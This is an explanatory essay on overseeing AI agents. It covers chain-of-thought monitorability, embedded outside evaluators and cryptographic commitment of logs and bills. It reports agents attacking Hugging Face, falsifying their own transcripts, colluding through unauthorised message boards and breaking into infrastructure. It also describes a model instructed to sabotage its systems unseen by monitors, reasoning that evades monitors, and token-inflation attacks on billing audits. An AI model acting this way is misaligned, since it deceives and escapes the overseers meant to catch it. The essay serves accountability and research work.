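Asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped. The models revealed more in their reasoning about the question than in their replies. After an alarm, the creator could question the agent and read both its reasoning and its reply, while the housing association could ask the same question but would see only the reply.

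### GPT-6 Astra

Early in 2026, evidence suggested that models had difficulty disguising their reasoning. OpenAI had asked 13 models to solve problems while following an instruction about their chain of thought, such as writing it entirely in lower case. No model followed the instruction in more than 15.4 per cent of cases. A model that cannot control the style of its reasoning probably cannot hide a plan in it either, although the experiment did not test whether models could deceive a monitor on their own initiative.

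Astra's results weaken that reassurance considerably. OpenAI reports that, among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Astra became better at controlling its reasoning during reinforcement learning, whereas a small open model in the earlier study became worse with further training of this kind.

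Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor when nobody has asked it to hide anything. Its traces are shorter than Sol's, often leave out the evidence a monitor needs, and are sometimes almost empty. Among longer traces, the difference between the models mostly disappears. It remains in a few tests because Astra gives a plausible reason for its answer without mentioning what influenced it. A monitor given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but one given the whole transcript generally did worse.

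Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, which weakens the argument that models need a chain of thought for hard tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so misconduct that takes long planning should still leave traces in its written reasoning. But more kinds of misconduct are now possible without written planning.

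OpenAI also instructed Astra to sabotage a simulated copy of its own systems without alerting the monitors. A sensitive monitor given the whole transcript caught nearly every successful attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes failed to give the sabotage top priority, the level that pages the security team. OpenAI built the sensitive monitor for this test and was not much concerned about its false alarms. A system that covers all of OpenAI's traffic has to raise fewer false alarms, so it will sometimes rank a real attack too low.

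OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra safer to release than Sol, because it misbehaves less. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. But the monitor judged these cases by reading the chain of thought, so if Astra writes down less of the evidence, some of the improvement may be due to the monitor missing more. Tests that count what the models did are more convincing. In simulated workplaces, when the models had no special instructions to ask for approval, Astra caused unintended results such as unauthorised payments in 3.4 per cent of cases, and Sol in 18.8 per cent.

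The reason for the loss of monitorability is unclear. Training that rewards or penalises the reasoning itself could be one cause, as OpenAI's March 2025 experiment showed. OpenAI has committed not to train its leading models this way, but it disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, but outsiders cannot check this.

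Another possible cause is Astra's architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, relays a report by The Information that part of Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. This lets it take more reasoning steps between tokens, and nobody can read those steps. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of this technique to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised more details of the architecture later.

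OpenAI has since said it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture do not explain why Astra controls its reasoning better. That may be right, but OpenAI has not published the evidence, and the statement covers only Astra's control over its reasoning, not the other things that make the model harder to monitor. Several of the critics Kahn quotes worry less about Astra than about what other companies will do if the technique becomes normal. In January, the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body OpenAI helped to found, had advised creators to prefer, all else being equal, architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning.

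OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. It has not said where the limit is.

### What outsiders learn from an alarm

If a monitor had blocked the false tick, the heating firm would have lost nothing and never heard of it. If the monitor had flagged the tick and an employee had let it through, the firm would have a strong interest in knowing, and the creator would have a reason not to tell it. Outsiders could not distinguish that case from one in which the monitor noticed nothing. So live inspection by the creator alone can prevent a great deal of harm, but outsiders learn nothing from it about the harm it failed to prevent.

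After the attack on Hugging Face, the outside researchers could not find out what had stopped many of the agents on 12 July. If a person or a program at OpenAI intervened, a record of the intervention would have shown who or what it was, what prompted it and why it did not come sooner.

For each alarm, the creator could keep a simple record of the action, the reasoning that came before it, the monitor's score and the settings in force. The record could also show when staff received the alarm, what they decided and when the run stopped. It should include actions the monitor blocked automatically, because an agent that repeatedly tries something forbidden is a problem even if it never succeeds.

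Someone other than the creator has to be able to check the monitoring record. A creator that reports 500 alarms and no serious incidents may have well-behaved agents or a monitor that misses most of what they do. To find out which, an inspector would need to see the alarms and a random sample of the actions that raised none. The inspector could also test whether the monitor catches known examples of misconduct.

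Without that kind of access, warnings that a company ignored can easily stay private. The public knows about Knight's 97 unread emails because the SEC investigated the firm and published its findings more than a year after the trades. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

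## Letting outside evaluators in under confidentiality terms

Checking a creator's monitoring records requires reading material that the creator keeps from everyone else. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators read such material under contract. The evaluator reads the records, promises to keep them confidential and publishes conclusions that outsiders could not have reached themselves. Outsiders still have to trust the evaluator's account of the records, but the evaluator does not work for the creator.

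An embedded evaluator works inside the AI company, with access to its internal systems and records. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about it and speak directly to employees. How much of what they learn reaches the public depends on the contract.

### What the contract settles

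Suppose the creator of the booking agent invites an evaluator to find out how often its agents give false answers on forms. The creator can pick an evaluator it expects to be gentle. If the creator also pays the evaluator, the evaluator could lose its next contract by writing an unflattering report. If the contract covers only test runs, the evaluator can't count the false answers that agents gave to real businesses. And if the creator supplies summaries instead of raw reasoning, the evaluator can't tell whether an agent lied or misread the tenant's message.

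Confidentiality terms may also require the records to stay in the creator's offices, in which case the evaluator can't check them while writing elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues ran into this problem when they described how an agent came to search for Hugging Face credentials. They were no longer on the premises when they added the story, so they could say only that another agent had probably given the order.

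Interviews can reveal problems that the evaluator would not have thought to look for. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, weeks before the period the investigation covered.

Most contracts of this kind let the creator redact confidential material from the evaluator's report. An approval right goes further by letting the creator block the whole report, but a broad redaction right can do almost as much damage. If the creator counts the rate of false answers as confidential, it may remove the number and leave only the statement that the evaluator measured it.

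A creator can retaliate against an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, for example by suing the evaluator or ending its access. It can also punish its own employees for talking to the evaluator.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026. They asked for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and could go directly to the company's board. Companies could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit. The signatories also asked for several evaluators at each company, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an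 unflattering report.

Some signatories work for organisations, including METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, that would gain access or income if companies accepted these conditions. That is a reason to examine their case closely. But under the letter's terms, these organisations could not do other significant business with a company they evaluate, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

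The letter recommends a more detailed set of terms called AEF-1, and names METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 among its early uses.

### Three agreements side by side

The table compares the investigation of the Hugging Face attack with two later agreements. The terms of METR's work at Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, described its agreement with OpenAI in an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives further terms of that agreement. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through its training.

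| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about 26 June to 13 July | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about models working against their developers, for agreed models and periods |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and the agents' message board | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, code, data and training results, with reasoning traces where available |
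| Place and time | OpenAI's offices, three people for six days | Anthropic's offices and hardware, six people | Inside OpenAI, six people for four months |
| Interviews | OpenAI staff answered questions | Anthropic says embedded evaluators speak directly to employees | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
| Redaction | Any non-public information; at most 30 raw quotations from the reasoning | Narrowly defined, and METR can dispute it in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but no finding merely because it is unfavourable |
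| Publication | One report, with a statement on important redactions | No veto for Anthropic over findings | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can prove it independently |

In all three cases the creator chose the evaluator. The later agreements allow much more time. Three people for six days is 18 person-days, while six people for four months is about 500 if they work full-time.

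### How the terms shaped the Hugging Face report

The researchers investigated seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI, including what the agents did, why they did it, and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI set the dates and excluded earlier incidents in training, its own response to the attack, and the agents' later break-in to its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July.

Leaving out that last week also weakened the evidence about the weeks that were in scope. The last week's transcripts might have shown whether agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but the researchers had no access to them.

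The researchers also could not test one possible explanation for the agents' cooperation, because the limits put it out of scope. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed orders from strangers on the board.

Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report containing more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets and any part whose original meaning they were unsure of with angle brackets. This is honest, but readers can't check a paraphrase, and the exact wording can matter a great deal in judging whether an agent knew it was doing wrong. Fortunately, several of the agents' clearest admissions are quoted directly.

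OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some figures, part of one agent's name and some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. The researchers stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise in the report.

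Such a statement reveals none of the creator's secrets, and readers learn from it that part of the account of the model's training is missing and that, in the researchers' judgement, no other important finding was left out without notice. But it cannot cover records the researchers never saw. OpenAI confirmed that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no sign of redaction. For the period from 26 June to 6 July, however, they saw only one transcript and had OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical steps.

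OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They disclosed in a footnote that a worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stand by their substantive conclusions. A reader should probably trust the report's facts more than its tone, which may be gentler than the researchers would have chosen if they didn't need companies' permission for future work.

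### From September's promises to October's terms

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would also admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

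Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters describes it as a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories did not specify how evaluators should conduct the reviews, so a company could meet this part of the accord while keeping considerable control over what an evaluator saw and published.

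The companies were less generous in private than their chief executives had been in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

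Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it left methods, conclusions and the choice of what to publish to evaluators it had worked with before, but reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

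The two accounts conflict less than they seem. Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI did not specify in its reply how much it would count as confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The companies have real secrets to protect, but a person with experience of such negotiations pointed out that evaluators may need the same information to judge how risky a model is. For example, a training method that is valuable to a rival can also explain why a model cheats.

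On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, so evaluators should examine that information and share their evidence and conclusions.

Boero (2026) claims in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic will not be able to silence the six evaluators. That seems right about their conclusions, although Anthropic can still make them remove evidence. METR can tell the public that it considers a redaction unjustified without revealing the hidden text. Anthropic would then have to defend a redaction that readers know about, which should discourage it from hiding things merely because they are embarrassing.

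These terms are a large concession compared with the control Reuters reported. Public pressure may have contributed, but one of Reuters' sources said talks with some evaluators had already changed by 8 October, before Reuters published its story.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. According to NDTV, Anthropic is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. METR is at the highest level. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest, but Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards.

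Giving a new evaluator limited access at first is sensible, because the company has not yet seen how carefully the evaluator handles secrets. But an evaluator that hopes for more access has a reason to avoid offending the company, and at the lowest access level the company can block publication of the evaluator's criticism. Anthropic could reduce this problem by announcing in advance what an evaluator must do to gain more access, and by excluding the evaluator's findings from that decision.

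### Who pays the evaluator

On 18 September, the day the open letter appeared, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's work will include testing Claude's safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

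Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The open letter's signatories would rule out an evaluator with significant commercial ties of that kind. Accenture is large enough to survive losing an evaluation contract, so it depends less on Anthropic's fees than a small research group might. But it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it could lose some of that work too if its report put customers off Claude.

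Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In a pooled system, AI companies could pay into a common fund while an independent body chose the evaluators. A company would then contribute the same amount whether or not the last report on it was favorable.

METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free API credits, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation. Credits spent on analysing transcripts do not pay salaries, so they give the company less influence than a fee would. METR still needs the company's permission for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

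### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on the 2025 paper that warned creators not to lose the ability to monitor chains of thought. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the Wall Street Journal did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation.

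In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes that OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

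The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They added that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

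Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers allegedly shared or with whom. A company may well have good reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets without permission, even with a respected nonprofit, but it may also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic. Keeping such details private is normal in employment disputes, but it means the public can't check OpenAI's denial.

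The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who knows that a colleague lost his job after working with METR, but doesn't know exactly what he did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reassure its staff by publishing rules on what they may tell evaluators and by promising to put any alleged breach in writing. The open letter's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who talk to them.

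### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. METR had helped write the report on the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce had exposed other hacking attempts that it linked to OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI had not simply picked friendly organisations.

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage this, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will have access to training data, monitoring systems, records of changes to the training, the rewards that models received, and the models' available reasoning traces.

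These records could help settle whether training put direct pressure on GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, a question only OpenAI has answered so far. If Astra is among the agreed models, Apollo could check which behaviour OpenAI rewarded and whether a grader saw the reasoning.

Under Apollo's redaction terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If Apollo concluded that one training exercise rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, OpenAI could keep the description of the exercise out of the report and leave the conclusion in. Apollo could then explain that readers have less evidence for the conclusion as a result. This is better than losing the finding, but the public would have to trust Apollo much more than if people could see the exercise.

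The terms for interviews are stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents a rumour or one employee's mistake from appearing as a finding. But under the same rule, METR and Redwood would have needed OpenAI's confirmation, or proof of their own, before publishing what researchers told them about message boards in May.

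METR's agreement covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. METR would set its own priorities within that run and look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a second test of its monitors. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the alignment assessment will be less extensive than METR proposed in October. METR argued that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

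Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Goodfire's work for OpenAI is hard to count as outside scrutiny because it is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will help them monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If that is right, Goodfire has shown some independence, but it is still awkward for it to evaluate a company that might buy it.

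### Promised access and actual access

Critics say OpenAI promised employee-level access and delivered less. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who helped discover the agents' edits on the German wiki, objected that the assessors' access is very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports that if an employee not on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

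OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek official confirmation of things they learn informally. This is a reasonable way to run a pilot, but it does not match Altman's promise. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the promise of 12 September.

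A narrow scope can make an evaluation better. Apollo's team of six can investigate four precise claims thoroughly, but might produce a weaker report if given a vague brief to assess everything. The restriction on conversations is harder to defend. Evaluators most need to hear from employees who want to report a problem that management has ignored, and those employees are unlikely to speak up if management will know. Internal messages could reveal a similar problem without anyone having to come forward.

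The main argument for voluntary access is what it has already produced. Reuters reports that there are no agreed standards or legislation for independent reviews, so OpenAI could have refused to let anyone read the Hugging Face transcripts. Instead, it gave the researchers access within weeks of the attack and twice invited them back. Without that cooperation, the public would probably not know that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, or have a reason to doubt OpenAI's account of the agents' motive.

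This is strong evidence that a willing company can help outsiders learn a lot quickly. A legal duty could have made OpenAI hand over specified records, but it might not have made busy employees help the researchers identify records they had not asked for. A company that expects hostile treatment may give an inspector only what the law requires.

But the same case shows that voluntary access is fragile. The researchers' third visit, which changed some of their findings, depended on an invitation that OpenAI did not have to send. They also admitted that wanting to keep getting such invitations had influenced how they wrote the report. Because companies decide when to invite outsiders, the public may hear less about the incidents a company most wants to hide.

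Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before its agreement with OpenAI, adds that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A right to publish does not oblige the company to change anything. Direct access to the board, as demanded in the open letter, would help because directors could no longer claim they had not been told about the findings.

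Even the best of these agreements leaves a large gap for the heating firm, because METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, which includes the transcript of a housing association's booking agent. The open letter's signatories accept the same exception, and Apollo will study training, tests and the use of models inside OpenAI. So embedded evaluators can investigate agents that a company runs for itself, like those that attacked Hugging Face, but they may never read a transcript from an agent working for a paying customer.

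The exception protects tenants' addresses and medical details, so creators should not simply drop it. The housing association's contract with the creator could instead let an evaluator read the transcript of a disputed run. The evaluator would tell the heating firm whether the agent had misread the message or lied, and leave out everything about the tenant that the firm did not need to know.

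## Proving facts about a log without publishing it

An evaluator who reads the transcript of the false booking needs to know that it is the original, because the creator stores it and could edit it before showing it to anyone. Cryptographic methods let the creator commit to the transcript's contents in advance, in a form that outsiders can keep but not read.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) sets out the general idea for computer systems that choose tax returns to audit or run a visa lottery. Publishing the rules of such a system could help people cheat or expose private data, and people might still doubt that the published rule had decided their own case. The paper proposes that an authority keep its rule secret but commit to it beforehand. A commitment is a short value, fixed in advance, that can later be used to check whether anyone has changed a record. The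 paper compares it to a sealed document held by a third party.

### Chains and trees of hashes

Commitments usually rely on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or to recover an unknown text from its hash.

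However, short text is easy to guess. If a log entry records only whether the agent ticked a box, anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. The creator therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeps the number secret. To open the commitment later, the creator reveals the entry and the number, which serves as the opening key described by Kroll and colleagues.

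A hash chain links the entries of a log. If e_i is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, the i-th hash is

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and on every entry before it. Suppose the log of the boiler booking has four entries: the tenant's message, the agent's reasoning, the tool call that ticks the box and the site's confirmation. If someone rewrites the reasoning, h_2 changes, and so do h_3 and h_4. Anyone with the original h_4 can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

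But a creator that controls the whole log can edit the reasoning and then recompute all the later hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that logs every decision about an agent's permissions in such a chain. The paper acknowledges that someone with enough access can rewrite the entire log, and that only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would reveal the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise warns that outsiders have to trust the operator if the log is kept inside the operator's own systems. So the creator has to give the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, or publish it.

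The creator can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last lodged a hash. If the agent ticks the box at ten in the morning and the next hash is lodged at midnight, the creator has fourteen hours to change the entry. A hash is only 32 bytes, so a creator could easily lodge one every minute.

A chain is inconvenient when an outsider should see only one entry, because checking that entry against the lodged hash requires all the later entries as well. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The creator hashes each entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries takes twenty rounds of pairing. The creator lodges only the root.

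Suppose the creator agrees to show the heating firm the log entry containing the reasoning just before the tick. It discloses the entry, the entry's random number and 20 hashes. The firm hashes the entry with its random number, joins the result to the neighbouring entry's hash and hashes the pair. It then joins that result to the hash of the neighbouring pair, and continues until it has used all 20 hashes. If the final result matches the lodged root, the entry was in the log when the creator lodged the root. The 20 hashes total 640 bytes and reveal nothing about what the other 1,048,575 entries contain. A log a thousand times longer would need ten more hashes.

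The web already depends on this method in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system protects billions of certificates, and earlier research showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. The same structure can prove that a newer version of a log extends an older one. Without that check, a creator could give one root to a regulator and a different one to an auditor.

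*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines these techniques for AI agents. It chains the events, groups them into trees, records the roots on a blockchain and encrypts each event so that the operator can disclose it separately. The design target is less than a millisecond of extra work per event, so processing time is a weak reason for not committing to a log.

A log can remain verifiable after private data is deleted from it. The aiAuthZ system can erase the contents of old entries, such as a tenant's medical details, but keep their hashes, so the hash chain can still be verified. The system also logs each erasure, which makes it harder for a creator to pass off a convenient deletion as routine.

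The encrypted reasoning blocks that some deployers store come close to a commitment, because the creator cannot edit a copy on the deployer's computer. But the deployer has to keep the block, and only the creator can decrypt it.

### An unchanged record can still be false

A matching root shows that nobody has changed an entry since the creator committed to it, but not that the entry was true. For example, a hash chain would have preserved the tool calls that agents falsified in July 2026 in the same way as the genuine ones.

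A creator could also commit to meaningless data, or destroy the key needed to open the commitment. Kroll and colleagues point out that an observer would then know the creator had misbehaved, but not how. An authority could respond by assuming the worst about what the missing record contained.

Omissions are harder to detect because a hash cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that its system does not try to guarantee completeness. The system protects the events that reach the recorder, but an agent's action may never reach it.

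Even a valid proof about a genuine entry can mislead. A creator could log two accounts of the same run and later reveal the more flattering one. An auditor could prevent this by requiring entries to be sorted by run number and step, which would put duplicates side by side. The creator could also disclose a harmless entry and withhold the next one, in which the agent decides to lie. The proof reveals the entry's position in the tree, so the firm could at least ask for the entries on either side.

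The best protection against false and missing entries is a second record that the agent does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps a log, which the firm signs and chains. A separate server records each approval, and a mail gateway records each email that leaves. The agent emails a document to an outside address after someone confirms it in the chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. If its record is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.

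Supporting the claim that every relevant email was approved takes much more evidence than disproving it. The gateway must have captured all of those emails, and each one needs a matching approval. If the server has lost an hour of its log, an email sent in that hour may be impossible to judge. An auditor detects a missing approval by comparing records from different writers, and the hash chain on the agent's log does not help with that.

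The heating firm's web server provides such a second record of the tick. The nearest equivalent for the agent's reasoning is the bill, which at least shows how many tokens the model used, but the creator writes the bill too.

### Checking the bill for hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning often makes up most of a customer's bill, so a creator could earn more by overstating the number of hidden tokens or by padding the reasoning with text that costs little to generate. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, cite a test of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They estimate that overstating the hidden tokens by 30 per cent could have added more than $12,000 to the bill.

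That calculation shows the incentive, not that OpenAI overcharged anyone. The nearest evidence from real services concerns visible text, not hidden reasoning. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 services that sell access to language models and flagged seven whose answers looked as if the provider had secretly lengthened them. The test compares a service's answer to an ordinary question with its answer to the same question plus a request to write more. A service that already lengthens its answers has less room to add text. A flag is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove that the provider lengthened its answers.

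To check hidden reasoning, an outsider needs either the creator's help or a good guess. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the creator's help and a trusted auditor. The creator divides the reasoning into blocks and converts each block and token into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It then builds a hash tree from the fingerprints and gives the auditor the root. When a customer questions a bill, the auditor requests a sample of fingerprints, along with the hashes needed to check them against the root. This tests whether the claimed tokens exist.

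Fake tokens could pass that test, so CoIn also checks relevance. Two small neural networks estimate whether the sampled tokens belong in their block and whether the block relates to the answer. If the result looks suspicious, the auditor checks more blocks. If every check fails, the customer can ask the creator to show the original text.

CoIn detected up to 94.7 per cent of padded traces when there were three fake tokens for every real one, but only 40.1 per cent when the fakes amounted to 10 per cent. The researchers reply that a creator has less to gain from a little padding. That is true of a single bill, but small gains could add up across millions of them. The check can also reveal some of an honest creator's reasoning. In one setting, the auditor saw the fingerprints of 38 per cent of an honest creator's blocks on average, and a language model could use such fingerprints to reconstruct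 the gist of the reasoning, though not its wording.

Customers can use PALACE, a method from Wang and colleagues, without seeing the reasoning or sending extra requests. A small language model reads the question and the answer and estimates how much reasoning the answer took. If the bill is far above the estimate, the customer has grounds to query it.

The estimates are rough. Wang and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is within 33 per cent of the true number, so for 3,000 hidden tokens, any estimate from about 2,000 to 4,000 is correct. By that standard, one version of PALACE was correct for 88 per cent of general questions, 64 per cent of mathematical ones and 58 per cent of coding tasks. Errors partly cancel out over many requests, so the method is more useful for a monthly bill than for a single booking.

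PALACE also needs to learn from examples of the creator's own questions, reasoning and answers. The creator has to supply these examples, even though they are the kind of text it hides to prevent distillation.

Both methods depend on evidence from the company under suspicion. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how a dishonest creator could exploit this. By reusing genuine reasoning as padding, they got traces past CoIn that were inflated by 1,469 per cent on average, which would turn an honest charge of $100 into $1,569. CoIn's relevance check can test whether text fits the answer, but not whether the model produced it for that request. They also raised PALACE's estimates by about 30 per cent just by making the answers wordier, and by 247 per cent for chosen answers by tampering with the training examples.

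Some changes make cheating harder. If the auditor chooses CoIn's relevance test only after the creator has committed to the trace, the share of fabricated blocks that pass falls from 73 to at most 28 per cent. Customers could also train PALACE partly on data from other sources. But a creator could still send a false bill without being caught if it looked plausible.

Even if the reasoning were published, a customer might not be able to check the bill, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. Hoque and colleagues tested a statistical audit designed for visible reasoning and overstated the total by 50.85 per cent without triggering the audit.

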